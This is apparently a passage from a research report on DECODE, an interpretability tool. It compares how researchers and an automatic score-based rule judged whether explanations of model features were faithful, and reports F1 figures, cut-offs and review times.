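The three researchers who tried DECODE could see nine scores for each feature: detection, fuzzing and embedding scores for explanations from each of three models. The researchers made little use of these scores. One ignored them because they seemed to reflect how ambiguous the examples were, not whether the explanation was faithful. Another said the scores had little influence on any decision. The third used them to confirm that a feature was well explained, but never changed a judgement because of them. When a score was below chance, this researcher looked at the examples again and found no new pattern.

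Kim and colleagues tested how well the scores would have worked without the researchers, using an automatic rule that classified features as well explained or not based on their scores. They compared the results with a reference set of 233 features, which one author labelled after consulting the reasons Claude Opus 4.8 gave for its own labels. Of the features labelled as having no coherent pattern, the rule correctly identified 10% and passed 58% as well explained. The researchers correctly identified 67% to 87%. Part of the reason may be the rule's lenient cut-off, an average score of 0.35, which is below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

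The rule recognised 84% of the well-explained features, while the researchers recognised 55% to 75%. Across DECODE's five categories, the rule's F1 was 0.36 and the researchers' ranged from 0.37 to 0.41. But the researchers' figures include many features they never inspected, which a classifier labelled by extending their judgements. On the features they inspected, their F1 was 0.60 to 0.65.

DECODE's detection and embedding scores used random negatives, so the researchers' indifference to those scores isn't evidence about scores that use hard negatives. A feature without a coherent pattern is likely to get a vague explanation, and near-misses should expose more vague explanations than random negatives do. The researchers took an average of 45 to 56 seconds to read a feature's examples and decide whether its explanations were adequate, so one person could check a hundred features in about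 an hour and a half. One researcher wanted to type in new sentences and see whether the feature activated, which DECODE didn't allow.
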